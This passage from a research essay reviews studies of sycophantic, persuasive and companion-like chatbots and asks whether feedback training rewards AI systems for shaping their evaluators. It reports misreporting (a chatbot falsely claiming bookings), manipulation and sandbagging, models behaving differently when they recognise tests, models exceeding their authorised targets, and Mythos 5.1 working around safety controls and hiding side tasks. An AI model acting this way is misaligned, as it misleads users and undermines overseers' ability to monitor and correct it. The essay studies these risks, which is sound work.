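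The company instead said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and hold back a release over problems with a model's behavior even if users liked the model in an A/B test. These measures would make another release like April's less likely, but they leave the reward for pleasing people in place.

Commercial pressure works against making models less flattering. The Decoder, summarizing reporting by the *New York Times*, writes that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone in October 2025 because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness, and that it wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In January 2026, the company said it had given users controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and was still working on the models' personality and trying to make them less preachy and overcautious. Letting people choose a tone is more open than having a model infer it from their ratings,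 but someone who wants flattery can still ask for it.

In 2025, the Meta researchers who trained a chatbot on users' heart reactions also argued for learning from such feedback, even though their chatbot had learned to keep saying goodbye.

In its first statement on the April update, OpenAI made its most specific promise about the feedback itself, which was to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But someone who has talked to GPT-4o every day for a year and campaigns to keep it would score very highly on long-term satisfaction, whether the model has served them well or has just become hard to give up.

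## Trials of what agreeable and companionable chatbots do to people

Several randomized trials from 2025 and 2026 come closer to testing whether chatbots change the people who use them, which the posts defending GPT-4o couldn't show. Researchers had people use chatbots for between a few minutes and four weeks, varied how agreeable or friendly the chatbots were, and then measured what people thought, felt and intended to do.

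For a chatbot to gain from shaping its evaluators, its answers have to change people, those changes have to make people's later feedback more favorable, and training on that feedback has to produce more such answers. These trials mainly test the first step. The researchers did not train a chatbot on its participants' feedback in any of the trials, so nobody observed all three steps together.

### One conversation about a conflict

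Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. They gave 11 leading models requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. (This seems to be a gap in percentage points, since the researchers used only Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with 51% of those writers.)

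They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma and read a reply that either approved of their behavior or criticized it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that either approved of their behavior or criticized it.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the affirming model were about 1 point surer on a 7-point scale that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas. In letters to the other person, about 75% of participants who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

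In the imagined dilemmas, a warmer tone made no significant difference to these effects. Neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI, although they trusted it less.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap could therefore come from the critical model making people reconsider. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues did use a neutral version in a test with 1,099 people (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 2026). A single conversation with the sycophantic version didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This test measured different outcomes, but it suggests that the contrast with a critical model matters a good deal.

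### How ratings would reward the affirming model

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the affirming model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again.

In the live chats, the affirming model's quality rating was 0.46 points higher than the critical model's. Judging by the published margin of error, individual ratings varied by about 1.4 points, so a random rating of the affirming model would beat a random rating of the critical one roughly 59% of the time. A reward model trained on comparisons with those odds would, by the standard formula, score affirming answers about 0.37 higher, and reinforcement learning would then make them more common. Even a slight preference for flattery would be enough, because a consistent preference remains after individual differences average out over many conversations.

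Asking raters to reward objectivity might not help either. Participants frequently described the affirming model as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The incentive could exist even if the chatbot didn't change anyone. But the conversation may also have made people surer that they were right, which would give them more reason to value advice that agreed with them and to rate it higher. The experiments can't separate these explanations, and they don't show whether people would judge the next chatbot differently.

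If people return as they said they would, selection of users would add to the incentive, but Cheng and colleagues measured only the intention.

### How much agreement people prefer

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of the same model, then choose one to continue with. About 55% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

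More sycophancy does not always raise ratings, however. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared a standard model with an "objective" version and two sycophantic ones, using 200 people who discussed policy and 198 who wanted feedback on emails. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the standard one. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers, accuracy was 82% for the objective version, 60% for the standard model and 9% for the most sycophantic one. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed modest differences in ratings.

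*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people considered a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than one with an ordinary level of sycophancy. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though this result was only marginally significant.

These findings are consistent with each other if approval rises with agreeableness up to about the level of current chatbots, then levels off or falls. The affirming model in Cheng and colleagues' live chats was about as affirming as leading commercial models, and Conlon and Schwardmann's standard chatbot was typical of the 54 other models they tested. If so, optimizing for ratings would make a blunt chatbot more agreeable, but not necessarily ever more flattering. A minority of users may still want more flattery than average ratings suggest, like the gameable users in Williams and colleagues'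 simulations.

### Agreeable advice and extreme views

Conlon and Schwardmann mainly asked whether sycophantic advice pushes people further the way they already lean. They gave 1,510 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants stated which way they leaned, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for a few minutes.

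The standard chatbot was clearly sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than when they decided alone. Even one-sided advice apparently contained enough useful information to moderate their choices. The effect was smaller with the more sycophantic version, but that version still didn't push people further apart than having no chat. Most of the 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment had predicted that the chatbot would make choices more extreme.

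This is strong evidence that not every agreeable chatbot makes people more extreme. It is weaker evidence about quarrels with a partner, where people want to be in the right, or conversations that last for weeks.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models how a long conversation with a chatbot could convince someone of something false. The simulated user weighs evidence perfectly but assumes that the chatbot picks facts impartially. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion, and with some probability the chatbot replies with whatever best supports it. Each reply shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so an undecided user becomes 99% sure of a false claim once the replies supporting it outnumber those against it by 12. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot, but it happens half the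 time with one that always flatters and can invent facts. Restricting the chatbot to true facts or warning the user about sycophancy makes it rarer but doesn't eliminate it. The model shows that people don't have to reason badly to be misled, but it doesn't establish how often real conversations follow this pattern.

### Setting friendliness like a dose

Chatbots can also appeal to people by acting like a friend. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials that tested this with 3,534 people in total. The researchers controlled how much a chatbot sought a relationship by changing its activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text.

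They started with thousands of pairs of replies, one personal and emotionally expressive, the other distant and formal. From these they trained a steering vector $v$, which shifts the model toward one style or the other. During each conversation, they added a multiple of it to the activations $h$ at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The dose $\lambda$ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Positive values made the model more relationship-seeking, negative values made it more distant, and zero left it unchanged. In a separate study, 297 people perceived the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose. Steering was also harder for users to override than written instructions. When simulated users asked a strongly steered model to change its style, its score moved by less than 0.25 points on a 10-point scale, while the scores of models following written instructions moved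 by about 4 points.

The dose affected the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. On a benchmark, sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trials used. This makes it hard to separate the effects of companionship from those of agreement.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to one version of the chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned whether people discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session with one of the versions and were surveyed again about a month later. Versions were randomly assigned within each trial, so the second trial can show whether one conversation was enough to produce an effect. People weren't randomly assigned between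 the two trials, so comparisons of one month with one session are less reliable.

### Liking less, wanting more

Psychologists distinguish liking something, the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, the drive to seek it out. The two usually occur together, but wanting can persist as liking fades, as when a gambler keeps betting with less and less enjoyment.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the distant ones. By the twentieth conversation, this gap had shrunk by 62%, to 4 points. About half of the drop came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, and the rest from people warming to the distant ones.

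Meanwhile, people became sadder about the end of each week's conversations. This happened with every version, but the increase was slightly steeper with the relationship-seeking ones. These were the average differences between relationship-seeking and distant versions in the main trial:

| Measure (0–100 scale) | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
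| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later on people's intention to seek companionship from AI or their belief that AI really is conscious. Those changes seem to need repeated exposure. The intention to seek companionship is the result closest to a system shaping its evaluators, because it concerns what people want from AI in future and the researchers adjusted for what participants wanted at the start.

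The evidence that "wanting" grows is weaker than the evidence that "liking" fades. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness once a week, and the increase came mainly from the last week, when all participants were about to lose access. Being sad that something is ending also isn't quite the same as craving more of it.

In an added behavioral test, people could end the study or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot. About 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session. Overall, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the distant ones.

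At the individual level, 23% of participants became sadder about parting with the chatbot while liking it less. This pattern occurred in one extra person for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with relationship-seeking versions, compared with those who discussed politics with a distant version. People were classified only by whether each measure rose or fell, so these figures include people who barely changed.

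Appeal, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a friendliness dose of 0.5 and fell at higher doses. Newer commercial models have been moving toward about that level.

### Why first-session ratings mislead a trainer

Developers typically collect ratings of single conversations, where relationship-seeking has its greatest advantage. Suppose a distant version makes fewer mistakes, and users would value that at 8 points on the engagement scale. After one conversation, friendliness is worth 11 points, so the friendly version would win. But that advantage falls below 8 points by the tenth conversation and averages 7.4 over the whole month, so a company relying on these ratings would pick the version that its users come to value less.

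Asking for ratings later would correct this mistake but could introduce another. At the end of the month, the friendly version still leaves people with a stronger wish for AI companionship, so a company that selected for continued demand would favor it even as people enjoyed it less.

The trial may also understate how misleading ratings would be in a real product. Payments probably helped keep people in the trial, whereas real users who tire of a friendly chatbot can leave, so the decline that Kirk and colleagues detected might never appear in a company's data.

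### Loneliness and other relationships

Kirk and colleagues found that using a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month briefly improved people's mood after conversations but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. People who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health afterwards than those who discussed politics. Comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the political conversations helped, rather than that the emotional ones did harm.

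Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, who discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before, and felt no less understood by them. The researchers suggest that being easily understood by a chatbot raises the standard people hold friends and family to. If so, it might also change how people judge other chatbots, but the trial didn't test this.

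The two trials had conflicting results on whether the appeal lasts. People felt increasingly understood by Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot but less and less understood by Kirk and colleagues' relationship-seeking one. The trials used different models, topics and manipulations, so it's hard to tell why the results differed.

Other trials have found little overall harm or benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with about 78 people per group at the end, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is over twice the size of the drop in social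 satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a University of British Columbia news release, describes a two-week trial with 296 new students. Texting another student every day reduced loneliness, but talking to a supportive chatbot worked no better than writing a one-sentence journal entry.

Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use different versions of ChatGPT for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). People who used it for longer each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, even after adjustment for their earlier scores. But the researchers didn't assign how long people used it, so growing loneliness may have led to heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't measure ChatGPT's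 average effect on people.

### Dropout, self-report and the missing test

Dropout is a modest concern in the longer trials. In Kirk and colleagues' main trial, 91% of those who began the conversations reached the final session, and dropout didn't differ between versions. About 84% of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbot users completed every session, with no significant difference between groups. Guingrich and Graziano lost 15% of their participants and analyzed only those who finished, which increases the risk of bias.

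Self-report is a bigger limitation. Nearly all the outcomes are answers to survey questions, and people may not do what they say they intend to. *Tailored to you* cites an earlier experiment that gives some reason to take such intentions seriously. After a 20-minute conversation with a chatbot, people reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships, but this evidence is also self-reported. Four weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend using a chatbot.

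The trials also didn't test whether people changed by a chatbot later give different feedback. Researchers could test this by adapting the method Google used with its search ads. After a month, they would give everyone the same unfamiliar chatbot and see whether people who had used a friendly chatbot rated the new one lower than people who had used a distant one. A developer could then train a separate model on each group's ratings and see whether the two models differed.

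## What the cases show about more capable systems

Most of the learners in these studies were weak by the standards of late 2026. The chatbot that learned to target gameable users had 8 billion parameters, and the recommender that learned to polarize its simulated users ran on a basic form of Q-learning. The argument that stronger systems will do more of this has four premises:

1. Developers will keep training or selecting systems on people's responses.
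2. Changing evaluators pays better than serving them.
3. More capable systems are better at finding ways to change evaluators.
4. Nothing else in training or oversight removes the gain.

All four have to hold for the same product. They could be true of a companion app and mostly false of a model that proves theorems, even if one company makes both.

### How much still depends on approval

Tasks with checkable answers depend least on human approval. If a computer verifies a proof, the model that wrote it can earn its reward whether or not anyone likes the proof. Such training can still go wrong, as it did when Gemini wrote itself easy tests, but it doesn't reward the model for changing anyone's tastes.

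Developers have other signals for questions that nobody can check automatically. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model, describes training toward the values in a written constitution. It also mentions paid workers who choose between answers, so human preferences still played a part in September 2026. OpenAI defended learning from users' ratings after the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

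A developer could instead train on a fixed model of what a person wanted at the start, but this could lock in those early preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps encouraging unhealthy thought patterns because its user approved of them at first.

People's responses also affect which models succeed after training, because companies compare versions on live users and users choose between companies. If people stay with whichever assistant flatters them, flattering assistants will gain users even if no developer trained for flattery. Selection by approval is therefore hard to avoid for any consumer chatbot, although approval may have much less influence on a model that mostly writes software.

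### Better service as a rival strategy

A more capable system can earn approval by doing a better job. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to lie about bookings in a simulation where the booking tool failed. A more capable agent might have found another way to make the booking, leaving no failure to lie about. But people tend to give more capable systems harder tasks, so failures may not become rarer as fast as abilities improve.

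Fewer failures could also make pleasing people a larger part of what training rewards. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $q$, and raters who can recognize a correct answer compare two of its attempts. The chance that only one is correct is

$$2q(1-q)$$

or 48% when $q$ is 0.6 and about 2% when $q$ is 0.99. In the other comparisons, raters have to choose on some other basis. It may be a good one, such as clarity, but it may also be a flattering tone or agreement with the rater's opinions. A model that is nearly always right can therefore still learn a lot from comparisons, and almost none of it will be about being right.

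The premise that changing evaluators raises the score more than serving them is also stronger than necessary, because a system can do both. Influence only has to raise the score for some people or some tasks. When 2% of simulated users were gameable, the chatbot exploited them and served the other 98% properly.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Earlier results were mixed on whether stronger learners find opportunities to influence their evaluators. Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommenders caused extra shift among their users only when their accuracy was above about 60%, which suggests that weak learners miss the incentive. Larger language models exploited gameable users more in two settings but less in therapy conversations.

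*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how capability affects influence on real people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared participants' agreement with that position, on a 100-point scale, with that of a control group that had no such conversation.

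| Change to the model | Extra persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times more compute, models with identical chat training | 1.83 |
| Ten times more compute, models tuned by their developers | 0.32 (not reliable) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| A reward model picks the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.32 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.63 |
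| Training on successful conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personalization | 0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive when given the same chat training, but how developers trained a model after its basic text training could matter more. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, yet matching the gap in persuasiveness between them by scale alone would take about 160 times as much compute, at the overall rate of 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

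The reward model is the part of the study closest to a system learning from its effect on people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Chai selected replies in a similar way to keep people talking. A developer who can measure an effect on people can therefore increase it without using a larger model.

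The experiments support the premise that optimization finds ways to influence people, but the researchers rewarded influence directly. A system trained on ratings is rewarded for influencing people only if they then rate it higher. The experiments also measured opinions about policy, which may have little to do with how someone judges a chatbot.

The models persuaded people largely by giving them a lot of information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Methods that increased persuasion often reduced accuracy. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a large Llama model to invent information made it no more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. Training a model to change people's minds could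 therefore spread false beliefs even if falsehoods persuade no better than truths.

In a follow-up a month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained. The researchers estimate that a model combining the most persuasive methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

Hackenburg and colleagues predict gains of 1.6 points from a model with ten times the compute of the leading models in their study, and 3.2 points from one with 100 times. They warn that psychological limits may constrain how far people can be persuaded. They also doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-heavy political conversations outside a study. An assistant that people already consult every day holds their attention more easily, although they rarely consult it to hear a political argument.

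### Memory, personal data and longer contact

More capable assistants can remember more about each person and work with them for longer, so in principle more strategies are available to them. A system could learn which arguments work on a particular user, or accept a slightly worse rating now to get better ones later.

So far, personalization has had small average effects. Hackenburg and colleagues told models people's initial opinions and the reasons behind them, and in some versions nine further details such as age and party. No method increased persuasion by more than one point. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, letting a chatbot remember earlier conversations made no detectable difference to how engaging, likable or helpful people found it.

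Averages like these could hide a large effect on a few people. If personalization moved 2% of participants by an extra 21 points and did nothing to anyone else, the average gain would be about 0.43 points, which is what the persuasion experiments found. The results don't suggest that this happened, but Williams and colleagues' simulation is a reason to look for it. Researchers could test for it by identifying susceptible people in one conversation and checking whether personalization has an unusually large effect on them in the next.

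People may also reveal more as they get used to a system. Kirk and colleagues asked people how comfortable they felt sharing personal information. Those who discussed emotional topics scored 4 points higher than those who discussed politics in the first week, and 9 points higher in the fourth. A chatbot that talks to people about their feelings would gradually have more personal information to learn from.

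There is less evidence about training over long periods, because Williams and colleagues' longer runs were unstable. A longer horizon can reward some kinds of influence and discourage others, so a company's choice of horizon may matter as much as its model's capability.

### The rise in friendliness

Commercial models became friendlier as they improved. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score how much each reply sought a relationship with the user, from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median 2025 model behaved like their experimental chatbot at a friendliness dose of 0.28.

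Training on approval could explain why newer models were friendlier, since people liked the experimental chatbot best at a dose of 0.5. But companies may also have decided that friendlier assistants make better products. The study tracked release dates, so it doesn't show that greater capability made the models friendlier. Comparing small and large models with the same training would test that better.

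If approval is driving the trend, the trend should slow as models get close to 0.5, because people liked higher doses less. If models went well past 0.5, average approval would no longer be a good explanation, and companies might be optimizing for something else, such as the loyalty of a small group that wants much more friendliness than most people do.

### Sycophancy and manipulation in the models of 2026

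Developers test for some of this behavior and train against it. In October 2025, OpenAI introduced tests for answers that encourage unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models are particularly useful because they cover both how well a model could manipulate people and how the finished model behaves.

Anthropic measures ability by having a version of the model with reduced or no safety training plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. In July, Anthropic found that this version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run an operation by itself. Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, scored in the range Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated and the test seemed to have become too easy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus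 5.5, released three weeks later, puts that model above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1.

The behavior of the finished models did not get worse in step with this ability:

- **Sonnet 5 (June):** Anthropic reported much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more replies that were discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.
- **Opus 5 (July):** It had the best overall result to date on an automated audit for misaligned behavior, according to Anthropic, and refused to run influence campaigns.
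- **Mythos 5.1 (September):** Its audit result was slightly worse than that of Opus 5 but better than that of its predecessor, Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, which is close to what the simulated booking assistant learned to do. But it more often followed instructions to state low-harm falsehoods.
- **Opus 5.5 (September):** Anthropic rated its handling of mental health conversations as comparable to that of Opus 5.

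In these reports, the ability to manipulate people tends to rise with general capability, while sycophancy and other misbehavior depend more on training. That counts against the premise that nothing offsets the gain from pleasing people. But the reports cover one company's tests of its own models, and running an influence campaign against strangers is different from shaping the people who supply a model's feedback.

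*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models from different companies. Each model played an assistant in 1,000 four-turn conversations with a simulated user, and GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative tactics. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150, significantly more than the other nine.

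Twelve of the models had scores on the Arena leaderboard, and those four were among its top five. If manipulation were unrelated to leaderboard rank, that would happen about one time in 100. Yue and colleagues suggest that greater capability may increase the risk of manipulation. They also point out that GPT-5.4, second on the leaderboard, manipulated less, so training may be able to make models more capable without making them more manipulative.

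The leaderboard, though, ranks models by which answers people prefer, so the models that scored as most manipulative may stand out for being well liked rather than for being capable. If so, the result would be even more relevant to training on feedback. With only 13 models from different companies, the study can't separate these explanations.

The scores are also open to question. Each scenario gave the assistant a private instruction about its main objective, so the test partly measured how models respond to such instructions. One of the most common tactics, "strategic sandbagging", was associated with simulated users who were better at resisting manipulation. DeepSeek-V3.2 also scored higher on sandbagging when the researchers told it to respect the user's autonomy. The judge may have counted some ordinary caution as manipulation.

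Denying facts and doubling down on falsehoods never appeared in the 13,000 conversations, while subtler tactics were common. Yue and colleagues think this is probably because standard safety training heavily penalizes open denial. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered out false bookings, the chatbot started talking users out of booking. Scores on a test of obvious flattery may therefore fall without any change in less obvious forms.

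### Models that recognize the tests

Measurements of behavior are harder to interpret when a model can tell that someone is testing it. A forum post, cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), compares Anthropic's figures for several models. During audits, investigators checked the models' internal activity for signs that a model was treating the situation as a test and letting this influence a real choice. They found such signs in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November.

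cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed what Mythos 5.2 did. If a model flatters people less when it recognizes a test, the improvements of 2026 are partly an illusion. The awareness could also have little effect, or make a model behave worse in an artificial scenario than it would with real users.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting. It also discusses "verbalized metagaming", OpenAI's term for a model reasoning in writing about how someone will grade or reward it. A model that thinks about its grader isn't necessarily trying to influence the grader. But it could adjust its answers to what a particular grader wants, which a model with no idea of the grader couldn't do.

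The tests can also become part of the selection process. If a company trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the best sycophancy score, it gives an advantage to versions that behave well only when they recognize the test. Testing models on realistic conversations that they can't easily identify as tests and checking their behavior after release would both reduce this advantage.

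### The dispute over recommenders as a test case

Much of the evidence about evaluator-shaping comes from recommenders, and people disagree about how much researchers can learn from them about advanced AI. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an EA Forum post by Vendrov and Nixon, argues that getting recommenders to serve people's real values would be good practice for aligning much more capable systems. Both kinds of work must handle scarce and imperfect human feedback, outsiders who try to manipulate the system, and the limits of human judgment. Recommenders also have billions of users, so researchers can learn quickly whether an idea works.

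Vendrov and Nixon guessed that making recommenders reliably serve people would solve 1–10% of the larger alignment problem, though they could imagine worlds where the figure was 0.1% or 90%. They also described how the work could backfire. A method might succeed on recommenders, lead people to trust AI more, and then fail above some level of capability. Tools for serving people's long-term goals could also help companies make more addictive products.

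Critics replied that the central concern about advanced AI is a system that plans deliberately, including in unfamiliar situations. They argued that a recommender mostly repeats what worked in the past, so a successful fix for one would provide little evidence about a system that could understand the fix and look for a way around it. They also considered the evidence of harm from recommenders weak, which makes it hard to know whether a proposed fix is an improvement. In a note added to their post in 2021, Vendrov and Nixon accepted that this evidence was weak and speculative but said their main argument didn't depend on it.

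Harmful long-term strategies arguably don't require a system that understands what it is doing. Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, so they can carry out sequences of actions toward a goal, and they constantly face new users and new content. The recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation learned to give up clicks early in a session to get more later, and it did the same with four users who weren't in its training.

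The critics can answer that the four new users reacted according to the same rules as the old ones. The recommender had learned a routine through trial and error, and could not have inferred from a description of a new platform that polarizing people would work there too. A language model might be able to, and might also predict which strategies its developers would notice.

Each side is right about a different question. Recommenders are useful for studying whether feedback rewards systems for influencing people and whether ordinary training teaches them to do it, especially because recommenders have so many users. But they provide almost no evidence about whether a system would recognize a new opportunity to influence its evaluators and take it against its developers' instructions.

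### Three conclusions of different strength

Someone who accepts that feedback can reward influence doesn't have to accept that training will find the reward, still less that a capable system will pursue it everywhere. These three conclusions need different evidence:

| Conclusion | What would raise confidence | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| The incentive exists | After months with one chatbot, people judge an unfamiliar chatbot in ways that would reward the first one's behavior | Large trials find that long use leaves people's later judgments unchanged |
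| Training finds it | A model trained on real ratings starts influencing users in ways that improve later ratings, and an otherwise identical model trained without those ratings does not | Long training on real ratings produces no such behavior, even in tests with real users' stored profiles |
| A capable system pursues it across contexts against its developers' wishes | A model uses new ways of influencing its raters despite instructions not to, and hides this | Strong models ignore such opportunities even when they show no sign of recognizing a test |

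The incentive for systems to shape their evaluators is well established in mathematical models. There is also good evidence for some forms of it in practice. People give somewhat better ratings to a chatbot that takes their side, and Chai kept more users on its app by selecting replies based on users' immediate reactions. There is much less evidence that a system would gain by changing people's tastes or standards, and the trials of friendly chatbots didn't test whether it would.

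Systems trained on feedback clearly learn to exploit what people already like. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye, and GPT-4o became more sycophantic after an update that added a reward based on users' ratings. But the evidence that training *selects* for lasting changes in evaluators still comes from simulations.

There is little evidence for the strongest conclusion, that a system has its own goal of being approved of and makes plans to achieve it. Williams and colleagues' chatbot carried harmful habits into new settings, but this suggests only a general tendency to say what users reward.

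The 2026 reports contain related evidence about models that exceed their instructions. OpenAI built a test, based on a real incident, of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and the more capable GPT-6 Astra in none, so greater capability doesn't always make such behavior more common. But a perfect score doesn't rule the behavior out, since a model with a true rate of nearly 3% could still show no failures in 100 cases.

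When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own, and the monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. However, Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at completing hidden side tasks undetected, which it took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

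Neither company was testing whether a model would try to shape its evaluators. Researchers could test this more directly by training a model on ratings, then giving it an unfamiliar tool for choosing which users are asked for feedback and telling it to choose at random. A model that had only learned to flatter people would have no particular reason to misuse the tool, while one that had come to pursue good ratings as a goal might send the requests to its happiest users. Researchers could repeat the experiment on models of several sizes, with and without training on ratings, to see whether any misuse depended on capability or on the feedback training.
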